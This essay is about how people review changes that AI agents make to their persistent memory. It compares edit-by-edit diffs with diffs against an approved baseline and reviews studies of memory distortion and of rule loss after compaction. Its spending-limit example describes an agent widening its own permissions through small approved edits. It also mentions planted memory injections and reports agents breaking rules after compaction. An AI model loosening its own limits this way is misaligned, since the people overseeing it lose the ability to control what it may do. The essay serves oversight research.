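# Edit-by-edit review versus comparison with a fixed baseline for catching slow drift in agent memory

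## How agent memory is changed and reviewed

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, which takes in and produces text, works on a task by using tools to do things such as search the web, edit files, run code and send messages. The model keeps nothing from one job to the next, because its internal parameters are fixed in training and the text it is working with goes away when the job ends. Developers who want an agent to carry something over therefore give it a memory store, a set of text files or records that the agent keeps between jobs and reads before acting. The agent writes much of this text itself, and also rewrites and deletes it.

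Some products ask a person to approve those changes. The reviewer can compare each new version with the one just before it, or compare the current memory with a fixed copy that somebody approved earlier. The same history can look quite different in the two comparisons, and which one the reviewer sees may determine whether anyone notices a slow change in the agent's aims.

Anthropic's guide *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes a run as one stretch of work in which the agent wakes on an event, does its task, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. Each run takes place inside a session, which is the transcript of messages and tool calls. Memory is the information that carries over from one session to the next.

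### What a memory store holds

Most stores hold a mixture of facts ("the test server restarts at midnight"), preferences ("Maria wants British spelling"), procedures ("run the tests before merging") and descriptions of the agent itself ("I handle refunds for the billing team"). Researchers have sorted this material in several ways. The blog alexop.dev uses CoALA, a scheme from a Princeton team, which splits agent memory into roughly what the agent has in view now (working), what it knows (semantic), how it does things (procedural) and what happened to it before (episodic).

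Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), a research report of 6 November, sorts memory by layer instead. It starts from the problem that an agent must decide what to remember before it knows what comes next. Park (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, a detailed Korean summary of the report, lists four layers: the raw transcripts, the notes that the agent picks out of them, wiki-like pages that link the notes by subject, and a short text that the system gives the model at the start of every session. The report distinguishes this memory from training, which changes the model's parameters. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, points out that people can inspect, correct and roll back external memory more easily than a change to a model's weights.

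A language model receives both instructions and information as text in the same input. Developers train models to give some parts of the input more authority than others, but nothing strictly separates sentences that inform from sentences that command. A line in an agent's memory file that reads "always copy the sales team" can therefore affect the model much as if the user had just typed it.

In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI use, describes finding such a line in his own setup. He had told his research tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work, but much of the best material in his field later began to appear as preprints and white papers. The instruction stayed near the top of his memory file and kept that material from him for months. Nothing showed up as an error, because the only symptom was that the tool's results lacked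 papers his colleagues kept sending him.

A false statement of fact in an agent's memory can misdirect it, even if it isn't phrased as a command. Anthropic tested its models on the video game Pokémon Red, and Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian news account of the report, describes one case. The player had to cross a mountain cave from west to east. Claude used a building near the western entrance as a landmark but recorded it as being on the eastern side, so when it left the building it acted as though it had already crossed the cave. With that note in memory, it fell from the same ledge three times, then walked back to the previous town and never reached the next one. This is a single demonstration by the company that sells the model, and it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

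That note sent Claude the wrong way but did not change its goal, which was still to cross the mountain. The important distinction for review is whether memory text is goal-relevant, meaning that it affects what the agent tries to achieve, what it may do, or when it must ask. "The office closes at six on Fridays" normally isn't goal-relevant, but "Refunds above €50 need Priya's approval" and "the main thing is to close tickets quickly" are. The border is not sharp, because a seemingly plain fact such as "Priya has left the company" changes when the agent must ask, and whom, when combined with the refund rule.

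### Versions in Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's hosted service for running agents. Its public documentation is detailed enough to follow a memory edit (one addition, rewrite or deletion) from beginning to end. The main source is Anthropic's developer guide, *Using agent memory*, as it stood in June 2026.

A developer first creates a store, which is a collection of up to 2,000 text documents of at most 100 kB each. The developer gives the store a name and a description, and can fill it with reference material. Anthropic advises using many small files rather than a few large ones. When a session starts, the developer can attach up to eight stores to it. The platform mounts each store as a folder under `/mnt/memory/` in the agent's sandbox, the closed-off computer environment where it works, and adds a short note about each folder to the system prompt, the standing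 instructions the model receives at the start. The developer can also add their own guidance, such as telling the agent to check the store before starting any task, which is Anthropic's example.

The agent reads and writes memory files with the same tools it uses for any other file. Its changes are saved to the store and reach every other session that shares it, without anyone's approval. Stores are read-write by default, but a developer can attach one as read-only, and the file system then refuses writes. Anthropic warns that with the default setting, if the agent handles untrusted material such as web pages, an outsider can plant text that makes the agent write something malicious into the store, which later sessions then read as trusted memory.

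The platform records every change as a memory version, which neither the agent nor the developer can later rewrite. According to Anthropic's API reference, *Memory Versions*, each version records whether the change created, modified or deleted the memory, and who made it: a human user, a program with an API key, a service account, or an agent in a particular session. If an agent made the change, the version identifies the session but not the person who started it. Saving a file without changing it adds no version. The only permitted alteration is redaction, which erases the content of an old version, such as a leaked password, but keeps the record that a change occurred.

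Each version covers one file, and there is no ready-made snapshot of the whole store. To reconstruct the store as it was on a given date, a developer has to take the newest version of each file written by that date and leave out the files that had been deleted by then. This works only while those versions still exist. The platform keeps versions for 30 days, and it keeps recent versions regardless of age. A file that seldom changes may therefore have a much longer history, while one that the agent rewrites daily loses its early wordings after a month. Anyone who wants to keep versions for longer, for instance as an approved copy to compare against later, has to export them. Deleting a store also deletes its versions.

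Anthropic's launch post, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, lists rollback to an earlier version as a feature. The service has no dedicated restore call, so a developer rolls back by retrieving the old version and writing its content back as a new edit, or by creating a new memory with that content if somebody has deleted the original.

Little of this changed between June and late November 2026. The November API reference still has only three calls for versions (list, retrieve and redact), so restoring a version must still be done manually. Anthropic has added a separate access label for the memory functions, dated July 2026, and version calls accept either that label or the older one.

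### Dreams

*Dreams*, Anthropic's guide to a feature that was still a research preview in mid-November 2026, explains that an agent's memory store fills up with duplicates, contradictions and stale entries over many sessions because writes to it are local and incremental. A dream is a background job that takes one existing store and between 1 and 100 transcripts of past sessions. It produces a second store in which Claude has merged the duplicates, replaced outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and added insights from the transcripts. The job takes from a few minutes to a few hours.

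The dream builds a new store and never modifies the one it started from. A person can read the new store, then either attach it to future sessions or discard it. If the job fails partway, the incomplete store remains available for inspection. The dream runs in its own session and leaves a transcript, so a developer can also watch it run.

In the Pokémon experiment, as Qubit reports, the researchers ran a dream over the folder with the false landmark. The model compared its notes with the word-for-word log and corrected the mistake, and the agent then reached the next town in a little under two thousand steps. Consolidation can therefore repair memory, but it can presumably also entrench a change. Replacing a contradicted entry with the latest value is plainly right for a telephone number. If somebody loosened a rule last month, though, the same policy drops the older, stricter wording and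 leaves a consistent text with no sign that the rule was ever different.

Developers can steer a dream with instructions, including a request to leave certain content unchanged, but these guide the model's synthesis and do not guarantee that the text stays the same. Anthropic notes that instructions to edit particular lines, such as replacing one sentence with another, generally have no effect, and that developers who want a targeted correction should edit the new store directly.

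When Anthropic announced dreaming in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), it made human review optional. Customers can let dreaming update memory automatically or have a person review the changes before they take effect.

### Where a person can be asked to approve

The earliest point to review a change to memory is at the single edit, before it takes effect. TOW, a workspace product that extracts facts about a company from its documents and chats, does this. Its help page, *Memory diffs*, defines a diff as a proposal to add, update, supersede or archive an item of memory. While a diff is "pending", it does not count as trusted knowledge. A reviewer opens it in an inbox and approves or rejects it. Reviewers have a sensible checklist, which covers whether the fact is true, whether the source is recent, whether the scope is right, and whether the change silently reverses a decision, a customer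 commitment or a technical constraint. But for an update, reviewers compare the proposed wording with the memory as it stands at that moment. Changes that the system itself has judged safe get the status "auto_applied", though TOW recommends that people look over the high-impact ones anyway.

Managed Agents has no such queue built in, though Anthropic mentions review workflows as one use of its API. A developer could attach the memory store as read-only, have the agent save its proposed edits elsewhere, and write the approved ones into the store under a human account.

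A person can also review changes at consolidation, when a dream has finished and the new store is waiting to be adopted. One decision then covers many changes. Another option is to audit the memory at intervals, whether or not any changes have been proposed. Only an audit would have helped Illingworth, because the line that caused his trouble had not changed and so would not have appeared in any queue of edits. Illingworth adds that asking the tool to state its rules would not have found the line either, so he had to read the file.

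People who work with agents have less and less time to spare for reading. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees, and that even non-technical staff would need half their work week to read everything their agents produced. Memory edits are only part of that output, so reviewing them would take less time, but the same people would have to do it.

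The size of the store also affects how long a full audit takes. In the Pokémon test, an older model, Sonnet 3.7, wrote nearly a million characters across 413 files, while the newer Fable 5 wrote about 43,000 characters in ten files and got further in the game. At six characters per word and 250 words per minute, a reviewer would need about eleven hours to read the first store and about half an hour to read the second.

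Researchers have not given much attention to how agent memory is changed and reviewed. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents that found more work on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing it, recovering it or giving it up.

### The terms, with an example

Suppose an agent buys supplies for a small office, and its memory contains the line "Ask Ines before any order above €100." On 1 March, Ines saves a snapshot, which is a copy of the whole memory store at one moment. The snapshot becomes a baseline when she reads it through, approves it, and puts it where the agent cannot change it.

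During the spring the agent proposes three edits. The first exempts regular suppliers from the rule, because Ines always says yes to them. The second counts a supplier as regular after one successful order. The third lets the agent place an urgent order with anyone and tell Ines afterwards. Each time, she sees an incremental diff, which shows what changed from the previous version, and the agent has a decent reason. She approves all three.

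A baseline diff would instead show her how the current memory differs from the copy of 1 March, however many edits lie between them. She would see that the rule had changed from her deciding on every order above €100 to her deciding on a few of them, mostly first orders that are not urgent. This is cumulative drift, a change in goal-relevant content that builds up over many edits and that nobody approved as a whole. Later sections cover the evidence that such drift occurs in real systems.

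Ines might also write a charter, a short statement of the agent's purpose and limits, and keep it outside the memory the agent can write to. "Buys office supplies; does not commit money without a person's consent" would be enough. Coding agents already have a similar division. The software company Tessl quotes Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic, who describes `CLAUDE.md` as the user's instructions to Claude and `MEMORY.md` as a scratchpad that Claude updates.

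Ines has now approved every edit between the old memory and the new one without missing anything, but it is an open question whether she has approved the new memory as a whole.

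## The two comparisons, and how small approvals add up

Ines's three edits changed the wording of a rule, and changes in wording are hard to measure. It is easier to see how approvals add up when the rule contains a number. Suppose a company's agent buys equipment and software, and its memory store contains the line "Ask a person before spending over $5,000." Tomas, the finance manager, approves a baseline that contains this line.

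That baseline is M₀. The first edit turns it into M₁, the second turns M₁ into M₂, and after n edits the store is Mₙ. Let d(X, Y) denote the differences between versions X and Y. The incremental diff for edit t is d(Mₜ₋₁, Mₜ), and the baseline diff after that edit is d(M₀, Mₜ). The two diffs are the same for the first edit.

### A spending limit that triples

Over a year the agent proposes twelve edits to that line, each raising the limit by 10%. It gives a reason every time, such as a supplier's price increase or a laptop order that waited four days for a signature. The company lets Tomas approve increases of up to 10% himself, but he must take anything bigger to the finance director. He approves all twelve edits, and the limit is now $5,000 × 1.1¹², or about $15,700.

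| Edit | Incremental diff | Baseline diff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 → $5,500 (+10%) | $5,000 → $5,500 (+10%) |
| 2 | $5,500 → $6,050 (+10%) | $5,000 → $6,050 (+21%) |
| 6 | $8,053 → $8,858 (+10%) | $5,000 → $8,858 (+77%) |
| 8 | $9,744 → $10,718 (+10%) | $5,000 → $10,718 (+114%) |
| 12 | $14,266 → $15,692 (+10%) | $5,000 → $15,692 (+214%) |

After the first edit, the $5,000 figure no longer appears in the incremental diffs, so Tomas would have to remember it or look it up. The limit has more than tripled, and the finance director, who was supposed to decide about large increases, has not heard about it.

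The agent then adds two sentences, in different files. Edit 13 puts "Renewals are routine" into its notes on suppliers, where it looks like a remark about how much work renewals take. Edit 14 puts "Routine purchases need no sign-off" into its notes on procedure. Tomas thinks of printer paper and cables, which cost far less than the limit, and reads the sentence as a description of what already happens. Each sentence is harmless alone, but an agent that combines them can renew a $90,000 software contract without asking anybody.

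| Edit | Incremental diff | Baseline diff |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Adds "Renewals are routine" | Limit $5,000 → $15,692; adds "Renewals are routine" |
| 14 | Adds "Routine purchases need no sign-off" | Limit $5,000 → $15,692; adds "Renewals are routine" and "Routine purchases need no sign-off" |

These two cases go wrong in different ways. The limit rose a little with every edit. With the renewals, nearly all of the change in what the agent may do came at edit 14, and a reviewer who worked out everything the agent could buy before and after that edit would have found a large jump. The incremental diff doesn't show the jump because it contains only the new sentence, not the existing sentence that gives it its effect.

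The baseline diff shows Tomas both sentences, though he still has to connect them. It shows both only because they were added after M₀. If "Renewals are routine" had already been in the approved copy, the baseline diff would have left it out too, and he would have had to read the memory itself.

### The argument for the baseline diff

The case for comparing memory with a fixed copy has four premises:

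1. Goal-relevant changes to memory come in small steps.
2. Each step passes review.
3. Reviewers do not add the steps up.
4. The baseline diff shows the total.

If all of these hold, a reviewer who sees only incremental diffs will let through a large change that nobody approved as a whole, while a reviewer who sees the diff against the baseline will at least see that change.

Small edits can add up to a large change, and a diff against the baseline contains that whole change by definition, except for edits that cancelled out before the comparison. Only evidence can show whether a reviewer would notice it among two hundred other changed lines.

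The claim that agents' memories change in small goal-relevant steps also needs evidence. They might change mostly in jumps, for instance when a dream rewrites a whole store at once, and an incremental diff would show such a jump. A mechanical rule like the company's 10% passes any small step, but a person who reads for sense can reject a 2% rise because the reason for it is poor. Whether reviewers add up the steps depends on human memory and attention, so we can't determine it by arithmetic.

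I think this last point carries more of the argument than it seems to.

 

Applying every incremental diff to M₀ in order produces Mₙ, so the incremental diffs contain everything in the baseline diff, plus details such as when each change came and what reason the agent gave. The baseline diff's advantage is that it shows the total change, so the reader doesn't have to add up the edits. If Tomas had kept a running note of the limit on paper, incremental review would have served him just as well. This assumes a complete record, and in Claude Managed Agents the older versions of a frequently edited file can disappear after 30 days. Once they do, nobody can work out the total change without a saved baseline.

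The argument also assumes that somebody would have objected to the total. The company may have grown, and a limit of $15,700 may suit it well, in which case the finance director would quickly approve the baseline diff. The diff brings the decision to the right person, but it doesn't show whether to approve the change.

### What a limit on each edit can guarantee

Write |d(X, Y)| for the size of the difference between two versions. If this size behaves like a distance, it obeys the triangle inequality: the direct route from one point to another is never longer than a route through a third point. Along a chain of versions, that gives

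|d(M₀, Mₙ)| ≤ |d(M₀, M₁)| + |d(M₁, M₂)| + … + |d(Mₙ₋₁, Mₙ)|

If no edit may be larger than some amount ε, the right-hand side is at most n × ε, so the bound on the total change grows with every edit. The total reaches that bound when all the edits are as large as the rule permits and point the same way. It stays below the bound when they partly undo each other.

Twelve rises of 10% increased the limit by 214%, more than the 120% they add up to, because each rise applied to a larger figure than the one before. Percentage change from the previous value is therefore not a distance in the required sense. Dollar change is, since the twelve steps, which run from $500 to $1,427, add up to the total increase of $10,692. Change in the logarithm also works. Each edit adds 0.0953, the natural logarithm of 1.1, and twelve of them add 1.144, which corresponds to multiplying the limit by 3.14.

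The company could tighten its rule, but to keep twelve edits within 10% overall, it would have to hold each one to about 0.8%, or $40 on the first edit. That would send almost every real change to the finance director, and thirty edits of that size would still raise the limit by 27%. A cap on the baseline diff applies to the total change, however many edits produce it. If the director had to approve any limit more than 50% above the approved figure, the fifth edit would need approval because it would raise the limit to $8,053. Someone who deliberately splits one large change into many small ones gets the same result as an agent that drifts unintentionally.

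The inequality also implies that a large rise made in few edits must include at least one large step, so incremental review works better when there are fewer edits. A rise of 214% in two edits must include one of at least 77%, which Tomas could hardly miss. Spread over twelve edits, the same rise needs no step above 10%.

For text, someone also has to define the size of a change. It could be the number of changed lines or the change in what the agent may do. Edits 13 and 14 together change very few lines, but edit 13 has no effect on what the agent may do, while edit 14 has a very large one. The triangle inequality holds for both measures, but a cap on changed lines doesn't limit changes in permissions. For example, deleting "not" from "do not renew without asking" changes only one word but lets the agent renew without asking.

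### Why "no material difference" does not carry over

Tomas could correctly say in his defence that none of the twelve versions differed materially from the one before it, but M₁₂ would still differ materially from M₀.

A relation is transitive if, whenever it links A to B and B to C, it also links A to C. "Costs the same as" is transitive, but "does not differ materially from" is not. With a tolerance of 10%, $5,500 does not differ materially from $5,000, and $6,050 does not differ materially from $5,500, but $6,050 is 21% more than $5,000.

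In 1956 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce modeled this pattern as a semiorder. Every option has a score, and a person prefers one option to another only if its score is higher by more than a fixed margin. Otherwise the person is indifferent. Someone may not care whether their coffee has 7 or 8 grams of sugar, or 8 or 9, and still prefer 9 to 7. So preference is transitive in this model, but indifference isn't. For a reviewer, this means that if M₁ is materially looser than M₀, and M₂ than M₁, then M₂ is materially looser than M₀. But if the reviewer finds only that each version is no looser than the one before, M₂ may still be materially looser than M₀.

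A word like "materially" is also difficult because it has no sharp boundary. Philosophers have studied such words since antiquity through the sorites paradox, named after the Greek for "heap". One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains apparently don't make one either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* gives three conditions for the puzzle: the cases must be ordered along some dimension, neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first case and false of the last. "A limit low enough to leave to the agent" meets all three if $5,000 clearly qualifies and $500,000 clearly doesn't.

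The encyclopedia also describes a "forced march" version, in which a competent speaker must judge each case in the series in turn and has no good place to stop. A reviewer working through a queue of edits is in much the same position, since an argument like "if $14,266 was fine, $15,692 is fine" sounds reasonable at every step.

Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong. Epistemicists hold that the word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. Supervaluationists hold that it is true that some step crosses the line, but not true of any particular step. Delia Graff Fara holds that the boundary shifts with the speaker's interests, so it is never where the speaker is looking. All three views have roughly the same consequence for review, which is that the reviewer can't find the bad step by inspecting the steps one at a time. Comparing the first version with the last avoids this search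 because the two differ enough to give a clear answer.

But a baseline diff helps only if the reviewer judges it without reference to the previous one. If Tomas accepts a rise of 77% over the baseline in June and then thinks that 95% in July is hardly different, he is again judging each small change against the last one he accepted. A cap chosen in advance prevents this, although it is somewhat arbitrary.

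Each memory edit usually brings some benefit, which the heap example leaves out. Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer includes such a benefit. A man wears a device that causes pain, and he can repeatedly turn it up by an amount too small to feel in exchange for money. Every increase looks worth taking, but he ends up in such pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to the start. Each of Tomas's approvals similarly saved somebody a wait.

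### The same problem in company accounts

Accountants have dealt with a similar problem. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a company that overstates a liability by $20 a year. Each year the company decides that $20 is immaterial, meaning too small to affect the judgement of a reasonable reader of its accounts. After five years the balance sheet is wrong by $100.

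Companies had been measuring such errors in two ways. The "rollover" approach counts only the error that arose in the current year, which is $20. The "iron curtain" approach counts the full amount needed to correct the year-end balance sheet, no matter when the error arose, which is $100. Rollover resembles the incremental diff, and iron curtain resembles the baseline diff.

The staff knew of companies that had relied on rollover until the accumulated error was so large that removing it would materially distort that year's profit. Some then concluded that the error should stay on the books permanently. A memory store could get into the same position. Once the company's employees have arranged their work around a $15,700 limit, returning it to $5,000 is itself a large change.

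The bulletin also has an example in which the cumulative method gives the smaller number. A company records $110 of revenue a year too early, and the next year does the same with $50. At the end of the second year the balance sheet is off by only $50, but that year's revenue is off by $60, the difference between the two errors. The equivalent in agent memory is a store that moves away from the baseline and then more than halfway back, so its last change is larger than its remaining distance from the baseline. The staff tell companies to calculate both figures and correct the accounts if either is material.

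The parallel with accounting is useful but incomplete. Accounts have a correct figure, whereas a baseline is only what somebody approved. Changes to sentences also often can't be added up the way dollar errors can. The bulletin gives the staff's view of good practice and doesn't measure how many errors each method catches.

### Slow drift as a signal in noise

All twelve edits to the limit went up by the same percentage, so anyone who laid the diffs side by side would have seen the pattern. Real edits would probably go both ways. Suppose that each edit changes the limit by m on average, with random variation around that average of standard deviation s, and that the edits are independent of one another. After n edits the expected total change is n × m. The random parts partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only s × √n. The drift therefore stands out from the noise by

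(n × m) / (s × √n) = (m/s) × √n

If the average edit raises the limit by 1%, with a standard deviation of 5%, m/s is 0.2. (Strictly, these are changes in the logarithm, so that they add.) The ratio of drift to noise is 0.2 after one edit, 1.0 after 25 and 2.0 after 100. One edit doesn't contain enough information for even a careful reviewer to detect the drift, because 1 point of drift is hidden in 5 points of ordinary variation. After 100 edits, the drift has grown to 100 points and the noise only to 50. The limit would typically be around $13,600 by then, and one standard deviation either way would put it between about $8,200 and $22,400.

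Even a ratio of 2.0 is not conclusive, because a store with no drift would show a rise that large, relative to its noise, about one time in 44. Reaching a ratio of 3.0 takes 225 edits.

Noise also builds up in the baseline diff. Even with no drift, 100 such edits would typically leave the limit as much as 65% above or 39% below where it began, and chance alone would eventually trigger a 50% cap. That alarm is correct, however the limit got there, if the company wants to know whether the agent can now spend much more than anyone approved. To find out whether the agent tends to loosen its own rules, the company has to allow for the noise.

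### Shewhart and CUSUM charts

Quality engineers have long had to separate slow change from noise. Prins (2003), in *NIST/SEMATECH Engineering Statistics Handbook Chapter 6*, describes statistical process control as comparing how a process is running today with how it ran before, to make sure it has not degraded. Engineers make this comparison with control charts, and two kinds of chart correspond fairly well to the two ways of reviewing memory.

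A Shewhart chart plots each measurement separately and usually signals when one falls more than three standard deviations from the target. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart keeps a running total of the deviations. SAS's *Cusum Charts Compared with Shewhart Charts* explains that each CUSUM point uses information from every sample so far, while a Shewhart point uses only one sample.

Applying this to memory requires measuring the size of each edit, with a target of zero, because a Shewhart chart of the spending limit itself, centred on $5,000, would already be a comparison with the baseline. The plain running total of the edits is then the distance from M₀ to Mₙ along the chosen scale, which is the baseline diff.

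A CUSUM chart refines that total. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, explains that a plain running sum wanders further and further even when nothing has changed. The chart corrects for this with the rule

C⁺ₜ = max(0, C⁺ₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

Here yₜ is the size of edit t in standard deviations, and k is a small allowance subtracted each time to keep ordinary noise from accumulating. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of tightening edits doesn't offset later loosening. The chart signals when C⁺ passes a threshold h. A second total tracks changes in the other direction.

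The online textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through an example with simulated data. The first seven measurements come from a process with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and the mean then shifts to about 56.5 for the next eight. All fifteen stay within the Shewhart limits of 35 and 65. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the CUSUM is 0.1 after the seventh measurement, then rises to 1.6, 3.0, 4.3, 4.98 and 5.9, crossing the threshold at the twelfth. Extra rules for detecting patterns on the Shewhart chart would have signaled at the fourteenth, but such rules also produce more false alarms.

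Engineers compare charts by average run length, the mean number of measurements before a signal. A good chart has a long average run when nothing has changed, since every signal is then a false alarm, and a short one when something has. Maghsoodloo points out in notes on quality control that people have to stop the process and look for a cause after a false alarm. The figures below come from the textbook chapter, except those for a shift of 0.25, which come from *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance of a control chart*, a blog post by the statistics software company JMP.

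| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM chart (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM chart detects a shift of half a standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, and it gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster when the shift is three standard deviations, so engineers often run both, much as the SEC staff ask for both calculations.

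Both charts are slow when m/s is 0.2. A Shewhart chart would need about 308 edits on average, only slightly fewer than the 370 it takes to give a false alarm. A CUSUM chart does better if its settings suit the drift. Bourazas gives the best k as half the shift one wants to catch, so k here is 0.1. With h raised enough to keep false alarms at about one in 465 edits, a standard approximation puts the average at roughly 110 edits. At twelve edits a year, Tomas would wait about nine years for that signal. The baseline diff would show the size of the total change long before anyone could show statistically that the agent had a tendency.

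Engineers can also make a chart more sensitive just after a repair, in case the repair didn't work. According to the textbook chapter, starting the CUSUM at half its threshold instead of zero cuts the average number of measurements needed to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 to 6.35, while the interval between false alarms shortens only from 465 to 430. Someone who has just rolled back a bad memory edit could likewise reasonably review the next few edits more strictly.

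### Where memory edits break the assumptions

These run lengths depend on assumptions that fit a factory better than a memory store. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a software vendor's guide, assumes that the mean and standard deviation are known and that the shift is present from the start. The calculations also assume independent measurements, and Maghsoodloo notes that Shewhart charts assume an approximately normal distribution.

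A factory can estimate its normal variation during a trial period, but a new agent has no past edits to estimate from, and an old agent's edits may already contain drift. If Tomas averaged the past year's twelve edits, he would get a rise of 10% per edit, and a chart centred on that average would raise no alarm as long as the limit kept growing at the same rate. Somebody therefore has to set the target at zero drift instead of calculating it from past edits.

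The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because an agent reads its memory before it writes to it. Once a rule is looser, the agent may be more likely to propose loosening it further. If the random parts of consecutive edits have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each additional step between edits, the drift needs about three times as many edits to stand out equally well, so 300 instead of 100. This feedback could also speed up the drift itself, and the total would then stand out sooner than the square-root formula predicts.

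The effects of memory edits are unlikely to be normally distributed. Most edits presumably have nothing to do with the agent's goals, but a few matter a great deal. If one edit accounts for most of the change, edit-by-edit review works better, for the same reason that a Shewhart chart is faster at detecting large shifts.

The most serious problem is that memory edits have no inherent numerical value. To chart them, somebody would have to score each one, perhaps +1 for loosening a rule and −1 for tightening one, and the chart could be no better than the scores. "Renewals are routine" and "Routine purchases need no sign-off" would probably each have scored zero on the day they arrived. The running total would then also be zero, and no setting of k or h would let the chart detect the change. A baseline diff at least shows the reader the two sentences.

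## Evidence that small memory changes alter what agents do

The case for the baseline diff assumes that goal-relevant changes to memory come in small steps. Tomas's spending limit changed that way, but that example was invented. Experiments can test whether real agents' memories change the same way, and most of the relevant ones date from 2026.

The studies measure three kinds of drift. Stored text drifts when a note's meaning changes. Behaviour drifts when the agent acts differently in the same situation. Goals drift when the agent keeps working towards something other than its assigned aim. A note can lose a date without affecting what the agent does, and an agent can start buying cheaper cables while still trying to do what Tomas wants. Nobody can observe an agent's goals directly, so researchers infer them from a series of choices in which the assigned goal conflicts with a rival one.

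### Plans that turn into facts

In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) checked 400 notes that language models had written about long conversations against the original conversations. Models did most of the checking, and human reviewers agreed with them on 96% of a sample. Of the 391 notes with a clear verdict, 78 contained something the conversation did not support.

Many of the errors were slight. One person in the conversations hoped to set up a sports academy, but the note described her as already building it. Another was learning about body modifications for his car, but the note listed them among the work he had done. A third had just taken up the violin and had been back at the piano for four months, but the note recorded that he had been playing the violin for four months.

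Liu and Zhao then followed notes through repeated consolidation, in which a model merges and rewrites what it has stored. With the model Gemma, 8.4% of notes had the wrong timing when first written, and 69.7% did by the fourth round. Errors of certainty, such as recording a plan as something already done, rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. With Qwen, timing errors rose from 7.0% to 91.1% and certainty errors from 12.0% to 92.6%. The set of notes and the writing model's settings also varied between rounds, so Liu and Zhao describe the rise without claiming that rewriting alone caused it.

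This kind of error could easily loosen a rule. For example, one careless rewrite could turn "Tomas may raise the limit to $10,000 in March" into "The limit is $10,000 from March". But the study's conversations were mostly about people's lives and hobbies, so the rates don't measure how often a permission would change this way.

The study also tested language models as reviewers. Before a note entered memory, a model compared it with the evidence and accepted or rejected it. Depending on the model and the method, these reviewers accepted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported notes. Giving them more of the conversation helped them keep valid notes, but it didn't reliably help them reject bad ones.

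A control experiment by Liu and Zhao explains part of the difficulty. They built notes that combined separate facts into a claim the conversation didn't support. When Qwen judged each note as a whole, it accepted 88% of them if the evidence included the separate facts and 10% if irrelevant text of the same length replaced those facts. The true facts made the unsupported claim look sound. A person who reads "Renewals are routine" and then "Routine purchases need no sign-off" may have the opposite trouble, because each statement looks sound and nobody writes down the conclusion that renewals need no sign-off.

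Liu and Zhao gave a model the correct note, a distorted note or no note, and kept everything else the same. Compared with the correct note, a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and a missing one raised it by 93 to more than 99 points. The results show that models accept their notes as true. They don't show how often a bad note matters in ordinary work, because the researchers chose questions whose answers depended on that one note.

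### Rules that disappear from summaries

Memory text also changes through compaction. When a long session approaches the model's input limit, the software has a model summarise it, discards the original and continues from the summary. Unlike a dream, compaction works on the current session and does not change the stored files. But the summary can omit a rule the agent loaded from memory, and the agent then works without it.

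Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents still followed a rule after compaction. Each episode began with a rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. A long stretch of harmless work followed, then a compaction, and then a request that the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program, rather than a model, checked whether the agent's action broke the rule. Chen ran nine such rules three times on each of seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes.

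No model broke the rule while it was still in view. After one compaction, models broke it in 30% of the 189 episodes in the plain compaction condition (27 per model), though the rate varied widely between models.

| Model | Rule in view | After one compaction | No rule given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 59% | 37% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 41% | 56% |
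| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 30% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 33% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 0% | 4% | 63% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 0% | 44% |

The last column matters because models that had never seen the rule did the forbidden thing only 47% of the time, pooled over all seven models. Compaction raised the pooled violation rate from 0% to 30%. DeepSeek broke the rule more often after compaction than with no rule, but the difference was only six violations, with 27 episodes in each condition.

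Chen traced the cause to the summary. When a summary left the rule out, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time, and when Chen put the rule back into the same summary, violations fell to zero. GLM-5.1 looked safe in the main test only because it wrote good summaries. It broke the rules in 53% of episodes when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries.

Compaction did the most damage to company-specific rules. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules about things like spending, regions and languages, but by only 6 points for general safety norms such as not disclosing private data, which models already learn in training. The rules in an agent's memory store are mostly company-specific. Violations kept rising with further rounds of compaction, reaching 78% after four. However, Chen had set a tight word limit for the summaries, and violations fell from 28% to 7% when the limit rose from 15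 words to 300.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports similar results from experiments on five models in four domains. Agents never overstepped their limits when the compacted text kept them, but did so in 87% of cases when it left them out.

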